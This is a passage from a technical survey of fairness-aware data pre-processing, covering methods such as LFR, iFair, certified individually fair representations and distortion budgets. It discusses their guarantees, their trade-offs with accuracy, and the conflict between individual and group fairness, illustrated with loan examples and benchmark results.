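| Expected distortion at most 0.1 for each record | 0.1 on average over random draws |

Squaring helps because it makes one large change cost more than many small ones.

A cap on the average also treats the lender's lottery and 20 certain flips the same, because both have an average distortion of 0.1. A limit of 1/6 for each record allows only the lottery.

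Averages also depend on who is in the data. A network may stay under a cap for the people in its training data but exceed it for people who apply later, and applicants with unusual records are the most likely to suffer as a result.

Neural networks can have a limit for each record too, if the limit is part of their design. For a numerical feature x, the output could be

x̂ = x + c · tanh(g(x)),

where g is the network's raw output and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. No value can then move by more than c, for any applicant and however the training turns out. The price is that the groups may remain distinguishable. In the example with normally distributed scores, setting c to 0.5 leaves a gap of at least 1 point between the groups' averages, and an adversary can still guess the group with a BER of 0.31.

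## Keeping similar people similar

A limit on how far each record may move protects the similarity between two people only loosely, because their records can move in opposite directions. Other methods work on pairs directly, aiming to keep people who are similar before the transformation similar after it. Most of these methods turn each person's features into a short list of numbers, called a representation or code, instead of returning a record. Lenders then train their models on the codes.

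### Describing people by their resemblance to prototypes

The proposal of Dwork and colleagues left two gaps. Someone had to supply the metric, and the method produced treatments only for the people already in the data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, tried to fill both. Their method, LFR, describes each person by their resemblance to a small number of prototypes, which are invented records with the same fields as real ones. The probability that a person with features x belongs to prototype v_k is

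P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where d is a squared distance with a weight for each feature. An applicant who closely resembles the first of three prototypes might get the code (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Training chooses the prototypes and the weights together, so as to lower the weighted sum of three terms.

| Term | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Group | Both groups have the same average probability for each prototype |
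| Reconstruction | Averaging the prototypes, weighted by a person's code, gives back that person's features |
| Prediction | The code predicts the recorded outcome |

Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted chance of approval is the average of these scores, weighted by the code. So if the group term is zero, the average predicted chance is the same in both groups.

That guarantee covers only averages. Suppose there are two prototypes. Half of group A has the code (0.9, 0.1), the other half has (0.1, 0.9), and everyone in B has (0.5, 0.5). The averages match, so the group term is zero, yet the code reveals everyone's group. A lender who approved people whose first number exceeds 0.6 would approve half of A and nobody in B. Zemel and colleagues used a linear predictor of S to test whether codes reveal group membership. If the groups are the same size, that predictor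 would score 0.5 on this example, the same as guessing.

No term in the loss compares two people. LFR treats similar people similarly only because the code is a smooth function of x, and nothing limits how steeply that function can change. LFR also learns separate feature weights for each group, so two applicants with identical records can get different codes if one is in group A and the other in group B. Zemel and colleagues did this on purpose, since high grades in economics might predict success at university in one community and excellence in sports in another. In the loan example, with credit band as the only feature, shared weights would bring the group term to zero only by giving strong and weak applicants the same code.

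LFR made the parity gap very small on German Credit, Adult and the records of 147,473 patients, while keeping accuracy fairly high. The researchers also trained codes on Adult to predict income while hiding gender, then used them to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the original features, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

### The consistency score

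Zemel and colleagues also introduced the most common measure of individual fairness in this field, the consistency score. It compares a model's decision about each person with its decisions about the k people whose records are most similar. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, corrected a slip in the published formula, which would have given an approved person with ten approved neighbours a score of 0.1 instead of 1. For n people, the corrected score is

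1 − (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_j |ỹ_i − ỹ_j|,

where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i, and ỹ is the model's decision. A score of 1 means that everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours. LFR scored higher than its three rivals on all three data sets.

Unlike the group tests, this score detects random replacement. If a coin flip decides each applicant's outcome, neighbours agree half the time and the score averages 0.5. But the score does not measure whether the decisions make sense. It stays the same if the lender reverses every decision, and it is a perfect 1 if the lender approves everyone.

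The score can also be high even when one person is seriously wronged. Suppose the lender refuses one of its 200 applicants and approves the rest, including that applicant's ten nearest neighbours. If the refused applicant is also among the ten nearest neighbours of ten other people, 20 of the 2,000 comparisons show a disagreement, and the score is 0.99.

### Preserving distances between people

Lahoti and colleagues' method, iFair, puts pairs of people into the loss itself. Let x* be a person's features without the protected attributes and x̃ the new record. Training lowers

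λ · Σ_i ‖x_i − x̃_i‖² + μ · Σ_{i,j} (d(x̃_i, x̃_j) − d(x*_i, x*_j))².

The first term penalises individual distortion, much as GANSan does. The second penalises any change in the distance between two people, with the original distance computed as if their gender or race were unknown. Two applicants with the same qualifications should therefore end up close together regardless of group. The first term is needed because a transformation can preserve every distance and still turn the best applicant into the worst. Both terms are sums, so keeping them small doesn't guarantee a good result for any particular person or pair.

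iFair has no group term, and a user need not decide in advance which group to protect. Its motivating example shows why Lahoti and colleagues wanted a different aim. In a search for "Brand Strategist" on the German job site Xing, the top ten results met a test of gender balance. But a man with scores of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked 5th, and a woman with 123 and 56 ranked 30th.

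The table shows how a classifier's results changed when it trained on iFair's records instead of the originals. The researchers tuned iFair to balance consistency and AUC, and gave protected attributes almost no weight in the distance at the start of training.

| Data set | Consistency | AUC | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.65 → 0.58 | 66% → 59% | 0.28 → 0.16 |
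| Adult, gender | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 84% → 78% | 0.19 → 0.15 |
| German Credit, age | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.66 → 0.59 | 74% → 73% | 0.19 → 0.02 |

Some of the gain in consistency probably comes from models that distinguish less between people. On the Adult dataset, predicting a low income for everyone is perfectly consistent and about 76% accurate, so an accuracy of 78% is only about two points higher. When the researchers tuned iFair for consistency alone, consistency reached 0.97 to 0.99, but AUC fell to 0.51 or 0.52, close to random guessing.

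Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair beats LFR on individual fairness at equal or better utility, which holds for COMPAS but not for Adult. On Adult, iFair's consistency was 0.01 higher than LFR's 0.92, but its AUC was 0.11 lower than LFR's 0.76. The gap in true positive rates between men and women on Adult also seems to have widened, from 0.10 with the original data to 0.22 with iFair.

In the job searches on Xing, iFair raised consistency from 0.93 to 1.00, but the share of women in the top ten fell from 32.5% to 31.1%. Employers who must meet a quota can add a separate re-ranking step afterwards.

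### Asking people who is comparable

iFair takes the recorded features at face value. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, start from cases where that seems wrong. Successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, because the two fields publish differently. An experienced recruiter knows this but could hardly write it down as a distance formula. It is easier to ask the recruiter whether two particular candidates are equally deserving.

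The method collects such answers in a fairness graph, with a link between every two people judged equally deserving. It then looks for a code z for each person that lowers

(1 − γ) · Σ_{i,j} W^X_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖² + γ · Σ_{i,j} W^F_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖².

W^X is large for pairs with similar features, and W^F is 1 for pairs linked in the graph. The first sum keeps the codes of neighbours in the data close, the second does the same for linked people, and γ sets the balance between the two. A further condition stops the method from giving everyone the same code. Each code is a linear function of the features, so new applicants can get one without anybody judging them.

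When it is hard to compare members of different groups without prejudice, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and linking people at the same rank. A lender would link the top tenth of A with the top tenth of B, and so on down. Feldman and colleagues' repair by rank also assumes that people at the same rank are comparable. Under either method, a lender who treats everyone at the same rank alike approves both groups at the same rate. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that these links ignore any real difference in risk between the groups.

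In one experiment, models predicted which of 1,993 US communities were violent. The links between communities came from residents' star ratings, which were available for about 1,500 of them. Only this method raised agreement between the model's decisions and the residents' judgements, and it nearly equalised the rate of "violent" predictions between majority-white communities and the rest. AUC and consistency measured on the recorded features both fell. Agreement with the judgements was 68% with ratings for all the training communities and 59% with ratings for only a tenth of them.

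The meaning of this result depends on whether the labels are right. The data set labels 35% of majority-white communities as violent and 86% of the others. If those labels are right, a model that predicted violence at the same rate in both groups would be a poor one, because its error rates in the two would add up to at least 0.51. The residents' ratings are not neutral evidence either, since, as the paper concedes, people tend to view the safety of their own neighbourhood favourably.

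In the COMPAS experiment, the within-group ranks came from the undisclosed commercial algorithm that produces the COMPAS risk scores, not from human judgement. The method performed about as well as the alternatives on accuracy and agreement, and better on group measures.

### Proving that similar people get the same decision

The methods so far encourage similar treatment on average. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) shows how to prove similar treatment for one person at a time. A regulator first defines who counts as similar. For example, two people might count as similar if they match on every category except race and their numerical features differ by at most a set amount. The data holder and the lender then proceed as follows.

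1. The data holder trains a network f that turns records into codes. Training repeatedly searches for two similar people whose codes are far apart, and adjusts the network to bring them together.
2. For each person x, a solver finds the largest distance ε between f(x) and the code of anyone similar to x, including people who are not in the data.
3. The lender receives f(x) and ε, and a solver checks whether the lender's model makes the same decision for every code within ε of f(x).

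If the check succeeds, everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x. The lender does not need to know the rule or see the record. The calculation is exact, so the certificate does not depend on how well training went or on who else is in the data. The calculation took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the data set. If the check fails, the person has no certificate, although the model may still treat them fairly.

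The next table compares ordinary training with this method, under a rule that allows both small numerical differences and differences in some categories.

| Data set | People with a certificate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48% → 98% | 83% → 81% |
| COMPAS | 31% → 76% | 66% → 64% |
| Crime | 6% → 63% | 84% → 82% |
| German Credit | 68% → 96% | 76% → 70% |
| Health | 25% → 97% | 81% → 81% |
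| Law School | 12% → 29% | 84% → 85% |

The accuracy on German Credit is no better than it would be if every applicant were predicted to have good credit, since about 70% of them do. The low share for Law School is partly due to a weak setting for the fairness term in training.

If a similarity rule uses numerical tolerances, no useful model can be certified for every possible person. Suppose that credit scores within 10 points count as similar. If applicants with every possible score had certificates, those with 600 and 610 would get the same decision, as would those with 610 and 620, and so on until everyone did. A lender who approves some people and refuses others must therefore leave applicants near the cut-off without a certificate, and a small difference matters most for them. A rule that uses only categories, such as treating people who differ only in race as similar, avoids this chain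 because it sorts people into separate sets. With such a rule, the method certified everyone in four of the six data sets.

The certificate also does not show whether the treatment is good. Ruoss and colleagues note that treating everyone equally badly would satisfy it, and that even a careful regulator may write prejudice into the rule without noticing. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) extended certificates to images. It uses a generative model to define which images count as similar, because there is no sensible measure of distance between the photographs themselves. The method raised certified individual fairness by up to 90%.

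The four methods for tables return different things, and only one of them returns a record that somebody could read.

| Method | What it returns | What it guarantees for a pair of people |
|---|---|---|
| LFR | Probabilities of belonging to each prototype | Nothing |
| iFair | A record with the original columns | Nothing for a particular pair |
| Pairwise fair representations | A short list of numbers | Nothing for a particular pair |
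| Certified representations | A list of 20 numbers | The same decision, if one of them has a certificate and the rule counts them as similar |

Even iFair can produce strange records, because each is a weighted average of at most 30 prototypes and categories become fractions. A person could be recorded as 0.6 nurse and 0.4 electrician. An abstract code avoids such false descriptions because nobody can read it as a description at all, but this also means an applicant cannot check it for mistakes.

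### Where the similarity measure comes from

All of these methods depend on a measure of how similar two people are, and they give little or no protection to pairs that the measure places far apart. The measure can come from experts, judgements about pairs, the data or a causal model.

Experts or regulators can write a rule, as in the certified method. A rule is easy to read and dispute, but it has to be simple, and it usually treats recorded numbers as meaning the same thing for everyone unless someone adjusts them. Judgements about pairs can reflect knowledge that nobody has put into a formula, but their quality depends on the judges, and they cover only the pairs judged. In a simulation of graduate admissions, judging 600 of 360,000 pairs was enough for about 90% agreement. Those judgements came from a model that included how merit worked in each group, and real judges would be less reliable.

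Learning the similarity measure from data means nobody has to judge who is similar, but the learned measure can reproduce the prejudice it was meant to counter. LFR's prediction term is lower when the weights help to predict past decisions. If loan officers refused people from certain ZIP codes, the ZIP code predicts those refusals, so a large weight on it lowers the term. Two equally reliable applicants from different ZIP codes then count as less alike. The group term counteracts this only to the extent that the ZIP code reveals the protected attribute. iFair does not use past decisions, but the weights it learns also define the distances in its fairness term. Training can therefore reduce that term by shrinking the weights, which makes everyone count as more similar, instead of by preserving distances.

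The causal approach compares a person with a hypothetical version of themselves who belongs to the other group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a simple form in which only the protected attribute, S, changes. Any model that never receives S passes this test automatically, even if it redlines by ZIP code. A stricter form also changes the features that group membership has influenced, as in the corrected world of Leininger and colleagues, and depends on the same kind of causal model.

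Suppose a test underrates everyone in group B by 100 points, so that two equally able applicants, one from A and one from B, score 650 and 550. iFair's second term penalises bringing them closer together, because their original distance is 100. A certified rule with a tolerance of 50 points does not count them as similar, so it allows the lender to approve one and refuse the other. The consistency score compares the applicant from B mainly with other people who scored around 550, including members of A whose ability is lower. A model that reproduced the test's bias exactly could therefore pass all three checks.

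### Whether the records are accurate

The same objection applies to every limit on individual distortion, because staying close to a record is good only if the record is accurate. If the second applicant's score is recorded as 550 but should be 650, correcting it counts as 100 points of distortion, while leaving the error in place counts as none.

A limit on distortion still has some value when records are wrong. By the triangle inequality, moving a record by at most c changes its distance from the truth by at most c. With a limit of 40 points, the applicant's score could rise only to 590, but no edit could make anyone's record more than 40 points worse. The limit is therefore a safeguard for people who do not know which edits are corrections. It does no harm when the records are right, but it prevents more correction the more biased they are.

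Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave the dispute its standard form. They distinguish what a decision-maker would like to know, such as diligence or intelligence, from what the data record, such as grades or an IQ score. The first they call the construct space, and nobody can observe it. Any claim that a decision is fair therefore rests on an assumption about how the two are related. They describe two such assumptions:

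- **What you see is what you get.** The distances between people in the data are nearly the same as the true distances between them.
- **We're all equal.** In the construct space, the groups have nearly the same distribution, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, so large gaps in the data come from the way the data were made.

The second assumption can be read in two ways, and the mathematics is the same for both. It can be a belief that the groups have the same abilities, or a decision to treat them as equal because any difference comes from circumstances, such as poor schools, for which no applicant should be penalized.

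Each assumption supports one kind of method. If the first holds, a rule that preserves distances in the data nearly preserves the true distances, so people who are truly similar get similar treatment. If the second holds, a rule that equalises the groups' outcomes does not discriminate, because it reproduces an equality that existed before measurement. Each method does harm when the other assumption is the true one. Equalising outcomes favours weaker applicants over stronger ones if the records are accurate, while preserving distances carries any bias in the records into the decisions.

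Friedler and colleagues place the metric of Dwork and colleagues under the first assumption, because only someone who trusts the data could know the metric. They place most work on group parity under the second, including the repair by rank of Feldman and colleagues, a paper that Friedler and both co-authors also helped write. LFR tries to combine the two. Friedler and colleagues also prove that yes-or-no decisions cannot treat all similar people alike, however accurate the data, for the same reason that certificates cannot be issued near a cut-off.

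One reply is that most real cases lie between these assumptions. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, treats them as extremes and sorts ranking methods by whether they aim at equal treatment or equal outcomes. Friedler and colleagues themselves acknowledge that biased measurement can widen a real difference. Suppose the lender's data show 60 good applicants in A and 40 in B, but the true numbers are 60 and 50. Leaving the data alone keeps 10 people in B wrongly marked as bad. Raising B to 60 corrects those 10, if the method finds the right people, but wrongly marks 10 others as good, so there are still 10 errors. Closing half the gap would be right, but only someone who already knew the true numbers could choose that fraction.

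The two assumptions can both hold if the data show no gap between groups. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that they contradict each other when the recorded outcome depends on the protected attribute, which is the only case in which anyone would want to alter the data.

According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), the data usually cannot fully show which assumption is true. The paper proposes a way to balance several group criteria, but warns that a method working on recorded data does not undo the harm from biased measurement. Recorded outcomes can expose a biased feature only if they are close to reality themselves.

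The second assumption, that the groups are equal, also gives no reason to prefer random replacement to a more careful repair. It can justify closing the gap between the groups, but it does not show which members of B the records underrate. The measure of discrimination in Friedler and colleagues' proof compares the overall shapes of the groups and the distances between them, so shuffling outcomes among the members of a group leaves it unchanged.

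### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. Individual fairness requires treating like cases alike, but someone must first decide which differences count, and that decision already involves a view about justice. Binns draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. If two people get the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, that person may be better qualified, and a measure of similarity can take this into account.

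The main example is a college admissions panel that concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of one group by 100 points on average. The panel could require equal admission rates, or it could keep individual fairness and treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. Dwork and colleagues had themselves imagined colleges adding points in this way. If the panel concludes instead that the gap reflects free choices, it has no reason to adjust the scores or require equal admission rates. On this account, the conflict arises when someone combines a similarity measure based on one of these views with a group target based on the other.

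In the earlier example, credit scores average 2 in group A and 0 in group B, with the same spread. If the lender believes that the whole difference comes from discrimination, it can add 2 to every score in B before measuring distances. The adjusted groups have the same distribution, so the earthmover distance between them is zero. By the theorem of Dwork and colleagues that links the two aims, every rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition then gives both groups the same approval rate. Two applicants who both scored 1, one from each group, are now 2 apart, so treating them differently no longer breaks the condition.

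Binns also considers whether individual fairness expresses the deeper idea that each person deserves to be judged on their own case instead of as a member of a category. A statistical model cannot judge people this way, because it produces the same output for everyone with the same features. It still generalises about groups, although the groups are smaller.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) accepts this argument. Benítez-Peña and colleagues are more divided. They argue that the two aims are formally incompatible, but they also report Binns's view that such conflicts may come from applying the measures to data shaped by inequality. These positions are compatible, because the proofs of conflict take the measure of similarity as given, while Binns points out that someone chose that measure.

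A better choice of measure still leaves practical difficulties. Like repair by rank, an adjustment of 100 points treats everyone in the group as equally disadvantaged, so individuals can still have a complaint even if the average is right. If discrimination explains only 60 of the 100 points, the correct adjustment leaves a gap of 40, and a legal or political demand for parity then conflicts with individual fairness. Binns could answer that parity would not be justified in that case, but a lender that must meet the 80% rule would still have to choose between the two.

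A false record is also different from an accurate one that needs interpreting. An SAT score of 1,500 accurately reports the exam result, even if it understates the applicant's ability. Changing it to 1,600 would make the comparison with other applicants fairer but would make the record false. Adjusting the measure of similarity makes the comparison fairer without falsifying the record. If a debt was recorded wrongly, however, the record itself needs correcting.

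### Methods that pursue both aims

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched the literature for work that formally combines group and individual fairness, and set aside the many papers that only mention both. They list 16 works, one of which is Binns's essay. Nine of the other 15 change the training of a model, usually by minimising

prediction loss + λ_G · (group penalty) + λ_I · (individual penalty).

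The user sets the two weights, and with them the balance between the aims. Like the penalties in GANSan, these apply to averages.

Only four of the works can alter the data before training: the distortion budgets of Calmon and colleagues, LFR, the partial corrections of Xu and Strohmer, and FairShap, a method from 2023. FairShap leaves the records unchanged and weights each one by how much it contributes to a fairness measure. It took between 0.03 and 453 seconds in the reported tests. It assesses people one by one but does not require similar people to get similar outcomes.

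Several newer methods learn codes. DualFair (2023) generates a counterpart of each person from the other group and learns similar codes for the two, while limiting differences between groups. Its training can take several hours. GIFair (2024) combines an attribute adversary with a term for individual fairness and takes 30 to 45 minutes on Adult. An earlier paper, *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019), uses a critic to make the groups' codes similar and offers theoretical guarantees for statistical parity and individual fairness.

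A 2022 proposal called accurate fairness instead requires each individual's treatment to match the true outcome. It suggests that some trade-offs come from biased data rather than mathematics. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, the method is attractive because nobody loses a correct decision to improve a group statistic. If they are inaccurate, it treats people according to the errors in the data. The method therefore relies on a form of Friedler and colleagues' first assumption.

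The evidence does not yet show which of these methods works best. The experiments rely mainly on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, and only nine of the 16 works have public code. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found only one study that systematically analysed fairness, accuracy and computing requirements together. They also found little guidance on how to set the weights, so a lender using one of these methods still has to decide how much individual consistency to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

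## What happens when the transformed data are used

A distortion budget limits changes to records whose outcome is already known. A new loan applicant has features and a protected attribute but no outcome yet, because the lender has not decided.

### Mapping an applicant whose outcome is unknown

The table in the budgeted method has a separate row for each combination of S, X and Y. Two rows therefore fit a new applicant, one for people the lender approved and one for people it refused. Calmon and colleagues take a weighted average of the two. Each row's weight is the share of past applicants with the same group and features who had that outcome. Summing over Ŷ as well leaves a mapping for features alone:

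p(x̂ | s, x) = Σ_y p(y | s, x) · Σ_ŷ p(x̂, ŷ | s, x, y).

Suppose the lender approved 40% of B's past applicants in one credit band and refused 60%. The table keeps all the approved applicants in that band and moves half of the refused applicants up a band. A new applicant from B in that band then moves up with probability 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The limit on distortion becomes an average too:

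c(s, x) = Σ_y p(y | s, x) · c(s, x, y).

If moving up one band counts as a change of 1, and the limits were 0 for approved applicants and 0.5 for refused ones, the new limit is 0.30. A new applicant whom the lender would have approved has a 30% chance of having their record changed, although the same record would have been left unchanged in the training data.

If both outcomes have the same limit on changes, that limit still holds whatever the weights. If the limits differ, the combined limit depends on the lender's estimate of p(y | s, x), which may be poor for rare profiles. The weights also come from the lender's old decisions, so if loan officers refused creditworthy people in group B, the average gives more weight to the row for refused applicants.

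The budget covers the changes in the table, including the change from Y to Ŷ, but not the decision Ỹ that a trained model makes about the new applicant.

### When the model may not use the protected attribute

Suppose again that the lender approved exactly the applicants in the strong credit band, 60 in A and 40 in B. The lottery withdraws each approval in A with probability 1/6 and reverses each refusal in B with the same probability, but it does not change anyone's credit band. New applicants therefore keep their true records, and the correction has to come from the model.

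A model that uses S learns an approval chance of 5/6 for strong applicants in A and 1/6 for weak applicants in B. If the lender approves applicants with the learned probabilities, both groups have an approval rate of 50%.

Without S, the model has to give everyone in a band the same chance. In the transformed data, 90 of the 100 strong applicants and 10 of the 100 weak ones have approvals, so it learns 0.9 and 0.1. The approval rates are then

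A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%.

The transformed data have no gap in outcomes, but the model's decisions have a gap of 16 points. The model also affects people whose records the table never changed. Strong applicants in B now have a 10% chance of refusal. On average, 20 of 200 decisions still differ from the original ones, but these changes narrow the gap by only 4 points.

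The guarantee returns if S gives no further information about the transformed outcome once the transformed features are known:

P(Ŷ | X̂, S) = P(Ŷ | X̂).

To satisfy this condition, every entry in the table must be a product, p(ŷ | x̂) · p(x̂ | s, x, y), and both factors are unknown. That makes the problem non-convex, because a mixture of two valid tables may not be valid. For example, one table could make everyone in A strong and approved, and everyone in B weak and refused. Another could make everyone in A weak and approved, and everyone in B strong and refused. In either table, the band alone determines the outcome. But if the lender picks one of the two tables at random for each applicant, all the strong applicants from A have approvals and all the strong ones from B have refusals, so the outcome depends on S within the band. (These tables violate parity, but mixtures of tables that satisfy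 it can fail in the same way.)

In the loan example, the condition has a direct consequence for individuals. If a model without S approves strong applicants with probability u and weak ones with probability v, the gap in its decisions is

(u − v) × (share of strong records in A − share of strong records in B).

The gap is zero only if the credit band makes no difference or both groups have the same share of strong records. A lender that wants the band to matter therefore has to change people's recorded bands to close the gap. If the lender removes S from the model, it has to make the correction in the features instead.

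The lender still needs S to make those changes. Khodadadian and colleagues consider it disparate treatment to give S to the classifier, but acceptable to use S in pre-processing. However, pre-processing and classification together form a rule that takes S as an input, so a court could treat the whole pipeline as using S.

### Altering the training data, new records or both

The next table compares these options in the loan example. In the lower two rows, the lottery also moves people to the band that matches their new outcome. The last column is for a lender that approves everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%.

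| Changes to training data | Model uses S | New applicants' records | Gap if decisions follow the probabilities | Gap with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | yes | original | 0 | 20 points |
| Outcomes only | no | original | 16 points | 20 points |
| Outcomes and bands | no | transformed | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes and bands | no | original | 20 points | 20 points |

The cut-off of one half restores the full gap in the first row because 5/6 is above it and 1/6 is below it. Calmon and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model's decisions follow the probabilities in the transformed data, but many lenders use a cut-off instead.

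In the last row, the model learns the same relation from the altered data as from the original data. Strong records still go with approval and weak ones with refusal, so people judged on their real records get the old decisions. Because this relation is also unchanged in the third row, the lender could leave the training data alone and transform only new applicants' records. Calmon and colleagues mention this as an advantage of keeping the original relation between features and outcomes.

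When both the training data and new records are transformed, changes to a person's record can still directly affect the decision about them. A strong applicant from A has a one-in-six chance of being recorded as weak and refused because of that false record, though the budget limits this chance. If the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L, moving a record by c changes the applicant's chance of approval by at most L × c. A cut-off does not guarantee this limit, since a tiny edit near it can reverse a decision.

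If a model judges people on their original records, those records are not distorted, but the decision about each person still depends on changes to other people's records. The 10% chance of refusal for strong applicants in B is an example. No budget in the table limits this effect. Measuring it requires comparing the decision about each person with the one that a model trained on unaltered data would have made. The mismatch between training data and real records can also make the model inaccurate, as it did in one of the GANSan scenarios.

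An organisation that alters records may also keep using an existing model, as in the work of Khodadadian and colleagues. They point out that altering the inputs can then make decisions more accurate as well as fairer, because the existing model may be poor. To get the most accurate decisions, their transformation replaces each person's features with whichever features make the model most likely to decide correctly.

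### Whether fairness in the data carries over

In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) study a data manager who alters records and distributes them to users, who train models of their own choice. If the altered features were independent of S, every model using only those features would satisfy demographic parity. Sohn and colleagues argue that requiring independence is stricter than necessary, because a model's predictions never depend on S more strongly than its inputs do, and often depend on it less.

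One method trains a model alongside the transformation and penalises dependence between the model's predictions and the protected attribute S. It also limits the average change in each feature and in the outcome. One network alters the features X using their original values and S, and a separate network alters the outcome Y. Because the feature network doesn't use Y, it can transform a new applicant's features without averaging over the unknown outcome.

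They prove a lower bound on how much fairer a user's model becomes. It starts from the improvement in the manager's own model and subtracts three quantities:

- how much more unfair the manager's model was than the user's on the original data;
- how much the two models disagree on the altered data;
- a term that grows with the budgets and shrinks as the weight on fairness increases.

The user is certain to gain only if the manager's improvement exceeds the total of the other three. The proof also assumes that the manager's type of model is flexible enough to include the user's, and that small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the predictions. Decision trees and methods built on them may violate the second assumption.

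The researchers tested five kinds of model, including random forests, a neural network and gradient boosting, on Adult and two other sets of US census data. Their method generally gave a slightly better balance of AUC and parity than four competing methods, including reweighing. Training methods that build fairness into the model did slightly better still.

The fairness of the results depended on which model the user chose. The paper measures unfairness by dividing each group's rate of favourable predictions by the overall rate, then adding up how far these ratios are from 1. The lender's original decisions would score 0.4. On the unaltered data about public health insurance, with disability as the protected attribute, a neural network scored 1.07 and a random forest 0.94. After alteration, the five models' scores had standard deviations of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.13 at the three budgets. Letting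 the method change recorded outcomes as well reduced these to 0.18, 0.21 and 0.12.

Changing the outcomes also improved prediction of the altered outcomes in the test data. At the smallest budget, the neural network's AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.804. However, Sohn and colleagues warn that training on altered outcomes makes predictions of the real ones worse.

An experiment on CelebA photos gives the clearest evidence that fairness may not transfer between models. The task was to predict blond hair, with gender as the protected attribute. The researchers compared their method with FAAP, which edits photos to make one existing model fairer without changing the model itself. They then trained a smaller network on each set of edited photos. The table shows how much a measure of unequal error rates fell from its starting values of 0.389 for the large network and 0.342 for the small one.

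| Method and budget | Reduction for the large network | Reduction for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues, 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.229 |
| Sohn and colleagues, 0.015 | 0.207 | 0.231 |
| FAAP, 0.010 | 0.190 | about 0 |
| FAAP, 0.015 | 0.160 | −0.067 |

FAAP's edits helped the model they targeted but not the new one. The −0.067 is within the margin of error. A data publisher who tests altered data on only one model could therefore easily overstate how fair the data are. This test of transfer is limited, because the small network has the same design as the large one, with half as many filters in each layer.

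Another test on CelebA used a model that predicted whether a person was smiling. The share of men classified as smiling rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, while the share of women fell from 53.1% to 51.1%. The published examples show that this happened because the method made men smile more and women smile less. The average change per pixel was tiny, but the edits changed the trait that the model was supposed to predict. Allowing larger edits made faces look unrealistic, and the researchers suggest adding a term that keeps the distribution of edited photos close to that of real ones.

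### What the FairPrep benchmark measured

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduces FairPrep, a benchmark built on IBM's toolkit. It applies a pre-processing method, measures the transformed data and then trains models on both the original and transformed data. The table gives the gap in favourable outcomes in the data before training.

| Data set | Original | Reweighing | LFR | Repair by rank | Distortion budgets |
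|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.195 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.195 | 0.050 |
| COMPAS | 0.135 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| German Credit | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.052 |

LFR reached its low gaps by giving nearly everyone the same outcome. The share of favourable outcomes fell from 24% to 10% on Adult and from 53% to 3% on COMPAS, and rose from 70% to 100% on German Credit. Its consistency score was therefore 1, the maximum, on all three data sets.

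Oldfield and colleagues conclude that repair by rank has little effect on its own. But the method changes the features but not the recorded outcomes, so it cannot change the gap in those outcomes. A fair test would examine the decisions of a model trained on the repaired features. In the earlier experiment by del Barrio and colleagues, repairing features nearly equalised such decisions on the Adult dataset.

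FairPrep can test models trained on transformed data, but the paper reports results only for logistic regression on the Adult dataset with reweighing. Across cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99, reweighing brought most group measures closer to parity, with about the same balanced accuracy. This supports reweighing, but because reweighing doesn't edit records, it provides no evidence about methods that edit them.

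Neither study follows individuals from their original record to a decision. Sohn and colleagues limit average changes and show a few edited faces. By "consistency", they mean similar results across models, not similar treatment of similar people. FairPrep includes the usual consistency score and the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals, but leaves further measures of individual fairness for future work. Newer methods may not have been tested more strictly either. Defrance and colleagues observe that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019.

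### Similar statistics, different people

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, trained an ordinary neural network on each of five data sets. They then applied five methods for reducing bias, tuned to reach similar accuracy and group fairness, and counted the people whose predictions differed from the ordinary network's. LFR was the only pre-processing method.

The overlap between methods is the number of people whom every method affected, divided by the number whom at least one method affected. It was below 9% on all five data sets, and below 2% for the parity methods on the Credit data. The measure is strict, because a person is excluded from the overlap if even one method leaves their decision unchanged. The methods also change very different numbers of decisions. On Credit, one changed 0.4% of decisions on average and another 18.4%, so the overlap could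 hardly have exceeded 2% even if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one. On Adult, the averages ranged from 8.6% to 18.9%, which would allow an overlap of about 45%, so the overlap of less than 9% there shows that the methods selected different people.

Running the same method again also changed who was affected. The table shows LFR's results over ten training runs.

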